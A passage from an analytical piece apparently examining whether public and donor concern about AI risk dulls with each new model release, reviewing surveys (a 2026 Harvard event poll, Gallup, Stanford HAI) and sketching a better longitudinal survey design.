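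Surveys come closer to measuring concern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk on whether AI could cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. The median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe if people develop advanced AI unimpeded rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less, which may reflect habituation, but they may also have taken the arguments into account long before. The audience also heard a talk rather than seeing a new capability, and the survey compared different people at one event, so it could not show a change in the same people over time, as habituation would require.

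National surveys don't suggest that the public has grown comfortable with AI. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. Stanford HAI's review of surveys from more than 30 countries reports growing nervousness. But people can become more worried overall while reacting less to each new model, and neither result isolates the reaction to a release.

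In a better survey, the same donors and potential recruits would answer questions every few months, whether or not a company had just released a model. Donors could report how much they plan to give to AI safety and to an unrelated cause, and researchers could report how likely they are to move into safety work. Asking people afterwards what changed their minds would be easier but less reliable, because they may name the most famous model rather than the one that persuaded them. A survey of people who already work in safety would also miss everyone who saw the same models and did nothing.
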